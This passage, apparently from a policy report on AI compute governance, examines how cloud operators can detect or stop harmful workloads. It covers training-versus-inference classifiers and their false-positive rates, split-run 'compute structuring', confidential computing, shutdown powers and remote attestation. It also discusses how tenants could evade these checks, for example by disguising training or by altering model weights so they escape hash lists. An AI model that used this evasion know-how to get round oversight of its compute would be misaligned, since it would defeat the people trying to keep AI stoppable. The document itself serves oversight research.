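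Earlier research had a similar gap. In 2022, Tang and colleagues published a classification challenge based on workload measurements from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system, and Weiss and colleagues compared ways of preparing such measurements for a classifier. Seferis and Fist (2026) wrote in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the available datasets do not represent frontier training. The 2026 experiments added newer chips and larger models, but the companies that run and rent frontier clusters still own the data from them.

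In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that classifying chips' activity from power use and similar measurements would be "likely difficult". They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record correctly labeled examples of the workloads they wanted to recognize. An operator could similarly ask a tenant, as a condition of a large lease, to run a sample of its training and inference while the operator recorded the telemetry.

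Scher and Thiergart were considering governments that try to deceive each other. Most cloud tenants have less money, less expertise and less to hide than a government, so the later experiments can be encouraging for cloud operators without contradicting this judgment. The experiments do not show that a classifier would still work against a government trying to deceive it.

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about limiting what the hardware can do. In one of their examples, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. An operator that rented out machines set up this way would have less need to work out whether a tenant was training. But it would have to set the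 limit before the lease began, and tenants who wanted to train large models would rent elsewhere.

### Why most flags could be false

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 jobs. A hundred are forbidden training runs, and the other 9,900 are not training at all. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the result would be:

correct flags = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false flags = 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

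In this example, only one flag in four is right, even though the classifier catches nearly every forbidden run. Precision in the researchers' test was 97.39%, because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. An operator whose machines mostly run other workloads can't expect precision that high. For nine flags in ten to be right with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.11%. The operator could lower the rate by raising the classifier's threshold, but would then miss more forbidden runs.

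The calculation treats each job as a single decision, but the published error rates apply to 30-second windows. A day-long job contains 2,880 such windows, and an operator could wait until many of them looked like training before flagging the job. If the errors were random, this would eliminate nearly all the false flags. They probably aren't, because an inference program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Finding the error rate for whole jobs would require measuring it on an operator's actual mix of work.

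The example also makes the classifier look more useful by assuming that all training is forbidden. Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,900 other jobs are permitted training runs. The classifier would correctly identify about 1,978 of them as training and flag them, along with 242 jobs that are not training. Of the roughly 2,319 flagged jobs, 99 would be forbidden runs, or about one in 23. More accurate telemetry would hardly improve this ratio, since permitted and forbidden runs may look exactly alike.

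To separate them, the operator needs to know who the tenant is, what it said it would do, and what the rules allow. If the rule concerns very large runs, the operator can also use its billing records to dismiss most flags, because most flagged tenants did not rent enough chips for long enough. It can then question the remaining tenants, which does much less harm if a flag is wrong than switching off their machines would.

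### Recognizing a run split among operators

One operator's billing records can't rule out a large run if the tenant does part of it elsewhere. Seferis and Fist call dividing a run to stay below a reporting threshold "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to avoid reports. They argue that operators could detect it by combining their records.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers can measure each job's computing and data traffic, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date. They say that the reporting is only partly in place, and that the main obstacle is getting countries to agree on it.

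Each operator would first sort its own jobs by three quantities: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the rate at which machines exchange data. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". The operator can ignore a job below all three. The operators or the central body would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If the combined number of operations or the combined operations per second exceeds a limit, an inspector would investigate.

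Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through cases and did not test it on recorded workloads. One of their main arguments is that a tenant can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that training requires, so simple thresholds are hard to evade.

The method Seferis and Fist propose would produce many false alarms. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging individual jobs from 10^24, because several smaller jobs might be parts of a larger one. They count the operations that the hardware could theoretically perform, so a tenant with about 390 H100s would reach 10^24 in 30 days at the chip's 16-bit peak, whatever it used them for. About 13,000 H100s would reach 10^26 in 90 days. A popular chatbot could therefore be referred for inspection repeatedly even if nobody was training a model.

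Seferis and Fist would rather carry out unnecessary inspections than miss a run, and they expect only a few companies to be large enough to matter. An operator that wanted fewer inspections would need a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's to distinguish inference from training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari say that the defense against split runs fails if tenants can pass off training as other work. The thresholds flag many innocent tenants. The classifier clears more of them, but it depends on trustworthy readings, so it is easier to deceive.

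Seferis and Fist identified only one case in which detection would fail: a training run whose parts need to exchange almost no data. They considered this unproven for frontier models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that progress in training with little communication could make large runs harder to detect and shut down. Operators would then have to rely more on knowing who their customers are, because they could learn less from traffic between data centers.

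### Workload type and harm

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not find a model that is breaking into someone's network. It could rule out the machines used for training, but if the tenant runs a chatbot, nearly all of its machines may be doing inference. The model performs the same sort of forward pass whether it is writing a poem or an attack program. An attack might differ from ordinary use in the length of the answers or the timing of requests, but many legitimate users also send long tasks at all hours.

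None of the classifiers described here distinguishes harmful inference from harmless inference. Rahman and Tajdari's detects whether a GPU is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp's, the most recent (September 2026), has only three categories, and their recordings are not labeled for harmful use. A researcher building a classifier for harm would need many labeled examples of harmful and harmless inference, and would have to show that their physical traces differed because of the harmful use, not merely because different models or programs were running.

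*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying a particular model. It uses detailed performance counters during inference to check a claim about the model's size. Its code repository (sept-usc's *Wave*) describes tests on three kinds of GPU in which the claimed limit was 25% below or above the true size. Rahman and Tajdari put the method's accuracy at 87–93% and say that collecting the counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-second calculation would therefore take 13 to 54 seconds, which rules out continuous monitoring of a paying customer.

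An operator looking for one known model could use size to rule out models that are much too small or too large. But many models are similar in size, and the tenant may have both harmful and harmless users on the same model.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers can tell the two apart today, but that this may get harder if their computing patterns converge. It also notes that developers increasingly improve models' performance by using more computing for inference, which rules about training runs do not cover. Seferis and Fist point out that removing the safety training from a model with published weights takes little computing, so it would fall below a threshold designed for frontier training runs.

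Physical measurements can sometimes reveal more than a workload's type. Gargiulo and Kulp cite security research in which outsiders recovered details of a model's design, and even users' text, from indirect traces of its computation. An operator that used these techniques to look for harmful requests would in effect be reading users' prompts. It would lose the main advantage of telemetry, which is that a tenant can agree to it without revealing what its users write.

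## What does confidential computing hide from the operator?

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the operator from reading a tenant's workload, even where a contract or a court would allow it. Without that protection, an operator that monitors only power and traffic could still choose to read the tenant's data. Confidential computing does not stop the operator from switching the workload off, and chip makers have never promised tenants that it would.

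AMD and Intel build confidential computing into their server processors. Nvidia added it to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell and Rubin. An AI workload needs it on both chips, because a program on the server processor loads the model, sends work to the GPU and collects the results.

### A confidential job from start to finish

The job begins when the operator's hypervisor creates a virtual machine and the processor protects it. On an AMD chip, each protected virtual machine has its own encryption key, which software cannot read directly. The chip uses encryption to protect what the virtual machine writes to its private memory, so a hypervisor that reads this memory gets only encrypted bytes, according to AMD (2020). On an Intel chip, the hypervisor has to send its requests to the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a part of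 memory closed to everything else. Intel says that if outside software tries to read the protected memory, the chip returns a fixed pattern.

The virtual machine leaves a small part of its memory open to the operator so that data can get in and out. It must encrypt that data itself, as a web browser does when it connects to a bank.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU then enters its confidential mode. At startup, the GPU loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. A key fused into the chip lets the GPU prove its identity. The GPU also closes a debugging connection and turns off its performance counters. The operator assigns the whole GPU to the protected virtual machine by pass-through.

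Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU set up an encrypted link. They agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same key from messages that don't reveal it to an eavesdropper. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. The operator can read the bounce buffer but doesn't have the key. It also can't alter the data undetected, because each message carries a tag that the receiver uses to check for changes. Both sides count the messages too, so a copy of an old one fails the check.

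The machine is now ready, but it cannot yet read the model because the weights are in an encrypted file and the tenant keeps the key elsewhere. The hardware first produces a signed report of its configuration and software, a step called remote attestation. If the report passes the check, a key broker, which is a service that holds the tenant's keys, releases the decryption key into the protected memory, as Nvidia describes in its reference design. If the operator had swapped in its own software beforehand, the check should fail and the broker would withhold the key.

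Finally, the model runs on the GPU, which computes on decrypted numbers as usual but keeps them in memory that the operator's software cannot reach. Users' prompts cross the operator's network encrypted, and the tenant's software decrypts them inside the virtual machine. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the keys for both kinds of memory.

### What changed between generations

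AMD's first version, from 2016, encrypted memory. A year later, AMD added encryption for the registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. For both versions, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but wasn't malicious. SEV-SNP, the version AMD described in 2020, is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. It records who owns each block of memory and lets only the owner write to it, so the hypervisor can't corrupt the tenant's data or replace it with an old copy. Intel's TDX has similar aims.

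AMD's 2020 paper acknowledged that under SEV-SNP a hypervisor might still work out which program was running from performance counters and patterns of memory use. AMD gave this low priority because a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the name of its database software. An operator trying to identify a model, however, would care more about which program is running than about the customer's data. According to AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026), Zen 5 processors have features that hide the encrypted bytes and shield the counters.

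Nvidia has extended confidential computing from single GPUs to whole racks. A confidential virtual machine could use one Hopper GPU, or eight if the traffic among them stayed unencrypted, which Nvidia allowed for performance reasons. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt that traffic, but software support came later. In August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could still have only one Blackwell GPU, according to Nvidia (2025). By 2026 the limit was eight, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

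The Rubin generation extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat called it the first platform to do so at that scale, and Nvidia has since announced full production. The rack uses Nvidia's own Vera processor, which supports confidential computing. Its predecessor, Grace, does not support the version designed for Arm processors, because Nvidia had settled the design before Arm finished the specification, according to an answer on Nvidia's forum, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*

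The GB200 racks that Oracle installed for OpenAI in Abilene combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace processors, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list only AMD and Intel processors as suitable. A tenant may therefore have recent Nvidia GPUs and still be unable to use the arrangement described above.

Large training runs faced another obstacle to using confidential computing. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes listed confidential mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data directly into and out of GPU memory. Large clusters rely on this feature to exchange results quickly between servers. In 2025, then, confidential computing suited inference on one server much better than frontier training across thousands. It could most easily hide inference, which is also the work that operators have the most trouble identifying as harmful or harmless.

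### What the operator loses and what it keeps

The table compares an ordinary virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself with a confidential one.

| What the operator might use | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of main memory | Can read, if the hypervisor's design and the contract allow it | Cannot read |
| Memory scanning | Possible under the same conditions | Does not work |
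| Main processor's performance counters | Can read | Intel TDX hides the tenant's; AMD offers protection from Zen 5 onward |
| Data moving between processor and GPU | Could intercept | Sees only encrypted data |
| Detailed GPU counters | Only the tenant can read them | Off, even for the tenant |
| GPU readings from the management controller | Power, temperature and other details | Basic health information |
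| Customer identity and payment | Keeps | Keeps |
| Number of chips and hours used | Keeps | Keeps |
| Power draw of servers and racks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Network volume and destinations | Keeps | Keeps |
| Scheduling | Keeps | Keeps |
| Network connection and power switch | Keeps | Keeps |

Three kinds of counters are involved. On the main processor, Intel's module saves the tenant's counters and wipes them before the hypervisor regains control. The tenant can use these counters if its virtual machine had permission from the start, and the attestation report records that permission. AMD's older chips revealed more to the operator.

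Nvidia says full confidential mode disables all performance counters on the GPU, since someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe these as the counters developers use to measure how their code runs. They do not say whether the tenant can still read coarser figures, such as the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training. A separate developer mode restores the detailed counters and keeps the encryption, but a GPU in that mode fails Nvidia's attestation check. A tenant that showed an operator detailed counter readings as evidence therefore could not also prove that its machine was secure.

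The third source is the server's baseboard management controller, which normally gives technicians very broad access. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every route through the controller that leads to tenant data and limits the rest to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". They don't specify whether this level of detail includes each GPU's power draw. If it doesn't, the operator loses one of the few measurements it could take without the tenant's help.

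The operator could still measure a GPU's power use from outside the chip, because encryption does not hide the current a GPU draws. A meter on the rack would work as before, and a probe on a GPU's power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested, should too. Confidential computing would not affect the operator's billing and network records.

For a large AI tenant, the two columns differ less than they first appear to. Even without confidential computing, an operator using pass-through cannot read the GPU's counters, and AWS says its staff cannot read the main memory. Confidential computing mostly removes the operator's option to gain access later. An operator that has never looked at a tenant's memory can normally do so after changing its hypervisor, rewriting its contract or being ordered to by a court, but with a confidential virtual machine it would have to ask the tenant.

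The protection against the operator is incomplete because all three makers exclude some advanced physical attacks from their guarantees, and the operator has the machines in its own building.

### Why the operator can still refuse to run the job

Security engineers usually distinguish three goals, which are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot change it unnoticed) and availability (the system keeps running). AMD, Intel and Nvidia each publish a threat model, which describes the attacks a design is meant to resist. All three models cover confidentiality and integrity, but they do not guarantee that the operator will keep a tenant's machine running.

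AMD is the most explicit, guaranteeing that the hypervisor can "terminate a guest at any time without the consent of that VM", where the guest is the tenant's virtual machine. The hypervisor can also give the guest no running time. Intel says that protecting a tenant against denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective" of its design. Nertney and Mandakolathur list removing the tenant's network access and disconnecting the GPU's power as examples of what Nvidia's technology does not protect against. These documents treat such actions as attacks on the tenant, but an operator could use the same actions to stop a model.

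The exclusion has practical reasons. To share one computer among several customers, the hypervisor must be able to take processing time away from any of them. Intel gives the same reason in its security specification for the tenant's operating system. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists control over resources and scheduling among the things the hypervisor retains. AMD treats the hypervisor's ability to regain control as a separate requirement, because a malicious tenant could otherwise seize a machine and refuse to leave. Chips also depend on an outside supply of electricity.

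An operator can stop a confidential workload without having the tenant's keys or defeating any of the workload's protections. But it has to stop the whole virtual machine, because it can't remove one model or block one user inside it.

Ending the job also destroys evidence. The encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so an investigator who arrived afterward could not decrypt what had been in memory. An operator that foresaw a dispute might do better to cut the network connection first, or to pause the virtual machine without deleting it. That would preserve the contents of memory until the tenant agreed to open them or a court ordered the tenant to.

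With bare metal the operator has fewer ways to stop a model, because it doesn't run the hypervisor and so can't refuse to schedule the workload. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run sensitive models on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and checks the environment itself, which Nvidia says keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". The provider still owns the building and the servers, so it can disconnect them.

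### Who uses it for AI, and what it costs

Several large companies have adopted the technology for AI or announced plans to. Nvidia says its confidential GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' own premises. Deepgram, which makes speech software, does something similar for customers in regulated industries. Nvidia also promotes its confidential GPUs on Microsoft's Azure and directs customers to confidential computing on Google Cloud.

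In 2025 Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on Blackwell machines that customers run in their own data centers. According to IT-Online, confidential computing protects both the customer's prompts and Gemini's code from unauthorized access. A bank could then run Gemini in its own data center without being able to copy it, though it could still shut the machines down.

These announcements show that the technology is available, but not how many GPUs run in confidential mode. VentureBeat reported a survey in which 18% of organizations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were trying it out. The survey covered every kind of computing, so the share for AI could be quite different.

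Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using confidential computing, at least for inference. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on. It tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 397 billion weights on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with and without the protection, running 4 to 256 requests at once. When prompts and answers were each 1,024 tokens long, the GPUs produced 2.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second with the protection on. When the prompts were 8,192 tokens long, the loss was 1.0% to 3.6%.

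The 98% figure is close to the best case. Only two of the fourteen results showed a loss of 2% or less, and the average loss was about 3.9%. If that average held at a larger scale, a tenant that needed 10,000 GPUs without the protection would need about 400 more with it. The extra GPUs would be expensive, but a developer worried about theft might well pay for them.

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the instructions and data that go to the GPU. Sending fewer, larger pieces of work reduces it. Blackwell GPUs can also skip the bounce buffer if the processor supports encryption on the connection itself, which saves a round of copying. Nvidia ran these tests on its own products and did not include training, so the results don't show how much confidential computing would slow a training run.

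### Protecting the weights and losing oversight

Cloud customers have clear privacy reasons to want confidential computing. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's design, compares a cloud customer to someone renting an apartment, who doesn't expect the landlord to go through their things or put cameras in the bedroom. Hospitals and banks have legal duties to keep data private, and some AI developers, such as Anthropic, rent computing power from competitors.

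Developers have another reason to use confidential computing, because without it an employee of the operator or an intruder could copy a model's weights from a running machine. The risk grows as developers spread their models over more data centers, some of them abroad. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that local employees, operators and governments may all be threats there, and that a model is only as safe as the least secure site that holds it.

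Preventing the theft of a model's weights also helps keep the model stoppable. A thief can remove the safeguards and run the weights on any suitable hardware, and neither the developer nor its usual operators would know where the stolen copy was running. This is a good reason to protect the weights of dangerous models, even from the companies that host them.

The hardware protects every tenant equally, so a criminal who rents a confidential machine under a false name gets the same encryption as a hospital. The operator has no key to decrypt the memory, even in an emergency, so it cannot scan for a known stolen model. If the police come with a warrant, it can give them only billing, power and network records.

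Confidential computing hides a workload from the operator, but the tenant's own software can still read users' prompts. A developer that rents confidential machines can therefore filter requests, keep logs and close the accounts of abusive users. It matters little that the operator can't see the workload if the developer does this well, but it matters more if the developer is careless or is itself breaking the rules, because the operator is one of the few outsiders who could otherwise have noticed.

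Customers don't always welcome monitoring by the developer either. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that it could retain data from customers of its Fable model, which it said was only to check for misuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, some large companies responded by limiting which models their employees could use and for what, because they feared for their trade secrets. The dispute didn't involve confidential computing, but it suggests that customers would resist at least as much if an operator asked to look inside their workloads.

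In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that hardware should keep large-scale computing private and secure against theft while also making it verifiable and subject to rules. For instance, a chip might report how much computing a training run used without revealing the weights or the data. Encrypted connections between chips might confirm which chips were working together, or limit how many could do so.

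O'Gara and colleagues developed their proposals from a 2024 workshop, and they acknowledge what is still missing. The chips would have to resist tampering by attackers with a government's resources, and their reports must not leak trade secrets. The design would also have to suit many kinds of chips and clusters, and manufacturers would need years to bring it to market. Nvidia's full confidential mode turns off the detailed counters to protect the tenant. The proposed system would need to keep some measurements running inside the protected area and sign them, so that an outsider could trust the totals without seeing anything else.

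Until such chips exist, operators can set conditions on who gets a confidential machine. They can do this in the virtual-machine version because the operator sets up the machine before handing it over. The operator could require a verified identity, a description of the planned work and a contact who can be reached at night. But as long as a less demanding operator exists, tenants who find these conditions too intrusive can go there instead, so the conditions will mostly apply to the tenants with the least to hide.

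## Can remote attestation tell an operator what is running?

With confidential computing, a tenant can check a signed report of the software on a rented machine before putting a model on it. An operator could use the same kind of report to learn what a tenant is running, if the tenant agrees to send it and the operator knows what software to expect. The operator could then confirm that a machine had started an approved program or loaded a particular model, but it would not learn what people were doing with that model.

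### From a key in the chip to a decision

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. It describes roles but does not specify exact message formats. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the verifier checks that evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's answer to make a decision, such as whether to release a decryption key.

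The process usually goes like this:

1. The maker builds a pair of matching keys into each chip. The private key never leaves the chip, and the maker issues a certificate for the public key. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes this arrangement. Anyone with the public key can check a signature that the chip made with the private one.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next layer before running it, which means computing its hash. Permanent code in the hardware measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel can measure an application.
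3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
4. The machine returns a signed report containing the hashes and the nonce. An old report would contain the wrong number, so nobody can pass it off as new.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of the software it expects.
6. The relying party receives the result and acts on it.

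A hash has a fixed length however large the file is, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns the word "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the machine measured the expected file.

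Nothing measures the bottom layer. The verifier has to take the maker's word that this layer works properly and that the factory kept the private keys secret.

### The tenant's question and the operator's question

Today's attestation products mostly help tenants check operators. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) say in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that attestation lets cloud providers show users that their workloads are running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with the expected hardware and software. Their sample design protects a tenant's encrypted AI model, so the operator's machine attests to what it is running and the tenant relies on the result.

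According to *AI attestation*, a page from the security software company Fortanix, attestation reports from Nvidia's GPUs cover the GPU's identity, firmware version, driver state and the security settings that isolate its memory. A verifier can use them to confirm that the GPU is genuine and properly configured. None of these items identifies the model, which the tenant's software loads later.

For the operator to ask what a tenant is running, the tenant's virtual machine must become the attester and the operator the relying party. The same hardware can sign the evidence, but the tenant's software controls where it is sent. Birkholz and colleagues advise attesters to send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust, and a tenant may not trust its operator with that evidence.

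The operator can ask the tenant to cooperate, or it can require attestation in the lease. The lease could say, for example, that the operator will connect a machine to the internet only after it passes attestation, and will disconnect it if new reports stop arriving. The operator could then disconnect the machine without first finding out what it was doing, because the missing reports would already breach the lease. RFC 9334 describes a similar safeguard against malicious software that prevents a device from restarting. A protected timer forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results.

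A tenant that rents from a competitor may be reluctant to reveal even the hashes of its software. An arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport could help. The tenant's machine would send its evidence to a verifier, receive a signed result and show only that result to the operator. The result can be as simple as a yes or no, so an independent verifier could confirm that the tenant's software was on an approved list without telling the operator which version it was. In an emergency, though, the operator would have to ask the verifier which machines were running the model it needed to stop.

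### One approved image

Suppose an operator leases 1,000 confidential machines on the condition that they all run one approved image, a file containing the operating system and the program that serves the model. The image also contains code that hashes the model's weights and loads only approved weights. The operator has inspected this code and put the image's hash on its list.

Each machine starts and sends an attestation report, and all 1,000 reports match. The operator now knows which model each machine is set up to run, something it could not have learned from power readings. If someone reports an attack by this model, the operator can shut down these 1,000 machines and leave on any others it leases to the same tenant under a different approved image.

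The hardware's signature covers the image, but code inside the image checks the weights. If that code were faulty, the machine could load a different model and the image's hash would still match. The operator therefore needs to know both the approved software's hash and what the software does.

The table shows what happens when something changes, both with this list of permitted software and with a list that contains only the hash of one banned model. It assumes that the machines report the hashes of both the image and the weights.

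| Event | Permitted list | Forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Accepts | Accepts |
| The tenant installs a security update | Rejects until the operator approves the new image | Accepts |
| The tenant trains the approved model further | Rejects until the operator approves the new weights | Accepts |
| The tenant loads an exact copy of the banned model | Rejects | Rejects |
| The tenant loads a slightly different version of the banned model | Rejects | Accepts |
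| A user asks the approved model to help with a break-in | Accepts | Accepts |

Changing one weight in a model with 70 billion produces a new hash. Developers often change all of them for ordinary reasons. Quantization, for example, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks a model of this size from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy may give similar answers, but the operator can't tell from the two hashes that the copies are related. A list of forbidden hashes would need an entry for every version of a banned model, including versions the operator has never seen.

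A permitted list catches all of these changes, but it also rejects harmless ones, and somebody has to keep it up to date. A tenant that uses three operating-system versions, four serving programs and five models could need 60 entries, one for each combination. Hashing each part separately reduces this to 12. That is manageable for a service that changes once a week. A research team that edits its training code all day would either wait constantly for approval or persuade the operator to approve an image that could run almost anything.

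Rules about use are even harder to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, gives examples of rules that countries might agree on. One would require AI systems to be on an approved list before deployment, and another would ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Attestation could help check whether a deployed system was on the list, but it would help much less with the ban on fraud, because an approved model can write both honest and fraudulent emails.

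### After the machine has started

Even a matching report may soon be out of date. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, note that most attestation checks a workload only once, usually at startup. The workload could later load unauthorized code or leak private data, and the original report would not reveal it. A fresh nonce does not solve this, because it shows only that the signature is new, and the signed hashes may still date from when the machine started.

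The framework, a draft that the nonprofit research organization MITRE wrote with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, adds checks while the workload runs. Software inside the TEE would repeatedly compare the operating system's kernel and the running programs with what it expected, then publish a verdict of pass, alert or fail. The raw evidence would stay inside the TEE, which protects the tenant's privacy and avoids exporting the gigabytes of memory that a kernel check may have to examine. After a failure, recipients of the verdict could block the machine's traffic or withdraw its keys. Spina and colleagues include cloud providers among the intended recipients, so their design suits an operator better than a single check at startup.

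*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that does some of this for machine learning, using TEEs on both the main processor and the GPU. It adds a kernel module that hashes AI applications at runtime and produces signed reports about them. A separate service compares the reports with a list of acceptable measurements and releases decryption keys to the applications that pass. But the user writes the list, and the system is designed to protect applications from administrators. To supervise a tenant with it, an operator would need the tenant to accept the operator's list.

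Repeated checks would detect that a tenant had replaced an approved program, but not that a user had started giving an approved model harmful instructions, because prompts change a model's behavior without changing its weights or code. This limitation matters especially for AI agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it, and calls for also attesting to the agent's capabilities.

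### Linking a model to its test results

Software can already tie a model's hash to the results of a safety test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which a developer loads an encrypted model into a TEE and an auditor loads an encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When the developer later serves the model from a TEE, the software checks the model's hash and aborts if it doesn't match the audited model's. Users receive a signed statement linking each answer to their prompt, the model and its score.

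The design also handles quantized copies by having a TEE make the smaller copy and sign a statement connecting its hash to the original's. A permitted list could likewise accept new versions by approving the process that produced them. This works only if the tenant makes the change inside a TEE with approved code, so it does not help an operator recognize a copy made elsewhere.

The prototype ran a quantized version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, mostly because ordinary processors run language models slowly. Confidential GPUs should greatly reduce the difference. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times, and Nvidia's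 later speed tests suggest it could be smaller.

An operator could use a system like this to require that tenants serve only models that have passed a particular test. The value of this requirement would depend on how good the test was. The prototype used standard benchmarks of knowledge, summarizing and toxic language, and a high score on those would be weak evidence of whether a model could break into a network.

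*AIR v1* (2026), an IETF draft from July, proposes a standard signed receipt for every answer. The receipt links the model's identity to hashes of the request and the response, so that a third party can check it later. An investigator who had the text of a harmful answer could then identify the model that wrote it. But no company sells complete certificates of this kind yet, and *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of methods for governing inference, rates them as still requiring research and development.

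### Proposals to build oversight into hardware

Researchers have proposed much more ambitious uses of attestation, mainly to help governments check AI companies or other governments. O'Gara and colleagues want chips to report how much computing a job used. They suggest that a developer could also use TEEs to prove that it had run a safety evaluation or had not used a particular dataset.

Attestation reports are useful only if they cover every chip. A company could submit accurate reports for most of its chips and none for the rest, which is why O'Gara and colleagues also want a record of which chips were working together. This is less of a problem for an operator than for a regulator, because the operator knows which machines it leased out and can demand a report for each one.

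The same paper describes offline licensing, which would let someone stop a chip without the operator's help. The chip would contain a meter and run only with a signed license for a certain amount of computing. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another. Each license would name one chip and carry a number that prevents reuse. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on some of its processors. Offline licensing could be slow in an emergency. If regulators issued licenses for a month of work, a harmful model could keep running for up to a month after they decided to stop it. Much smaller licenses would shorten the delay, but every chip would need a reliable supply of new ones.

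Scher and Thiergart proposed using TEEs to show that the model a developer submits for evaluation is the one it deploys. They expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government. They also warned that most of the methods in their overview needed years of research and development.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what the hardware would have to do. Chips would sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model, and which model produced an answer. To prevent a company from leaving certificates out, the proposal relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Secure boot would have to stay on permanently, and tampering with it would have to leave visible traces. The approved software would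 also need to recognize a model's weights and data even if someone had tried to obscure them, which is still an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips is secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the hardware. Replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also suggest separate monitoring devices, such as network taps and power sensors, which inspectors could check and replace without replacing the AI chips.

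Like Scher and Thiergart, they focus on governments that cheat and on jobs that keep thousands of chips busy for months. An operator usually faces a weaker opponent than a government, but the workload the operator is looking for may be far too small for most of these methods to detect.

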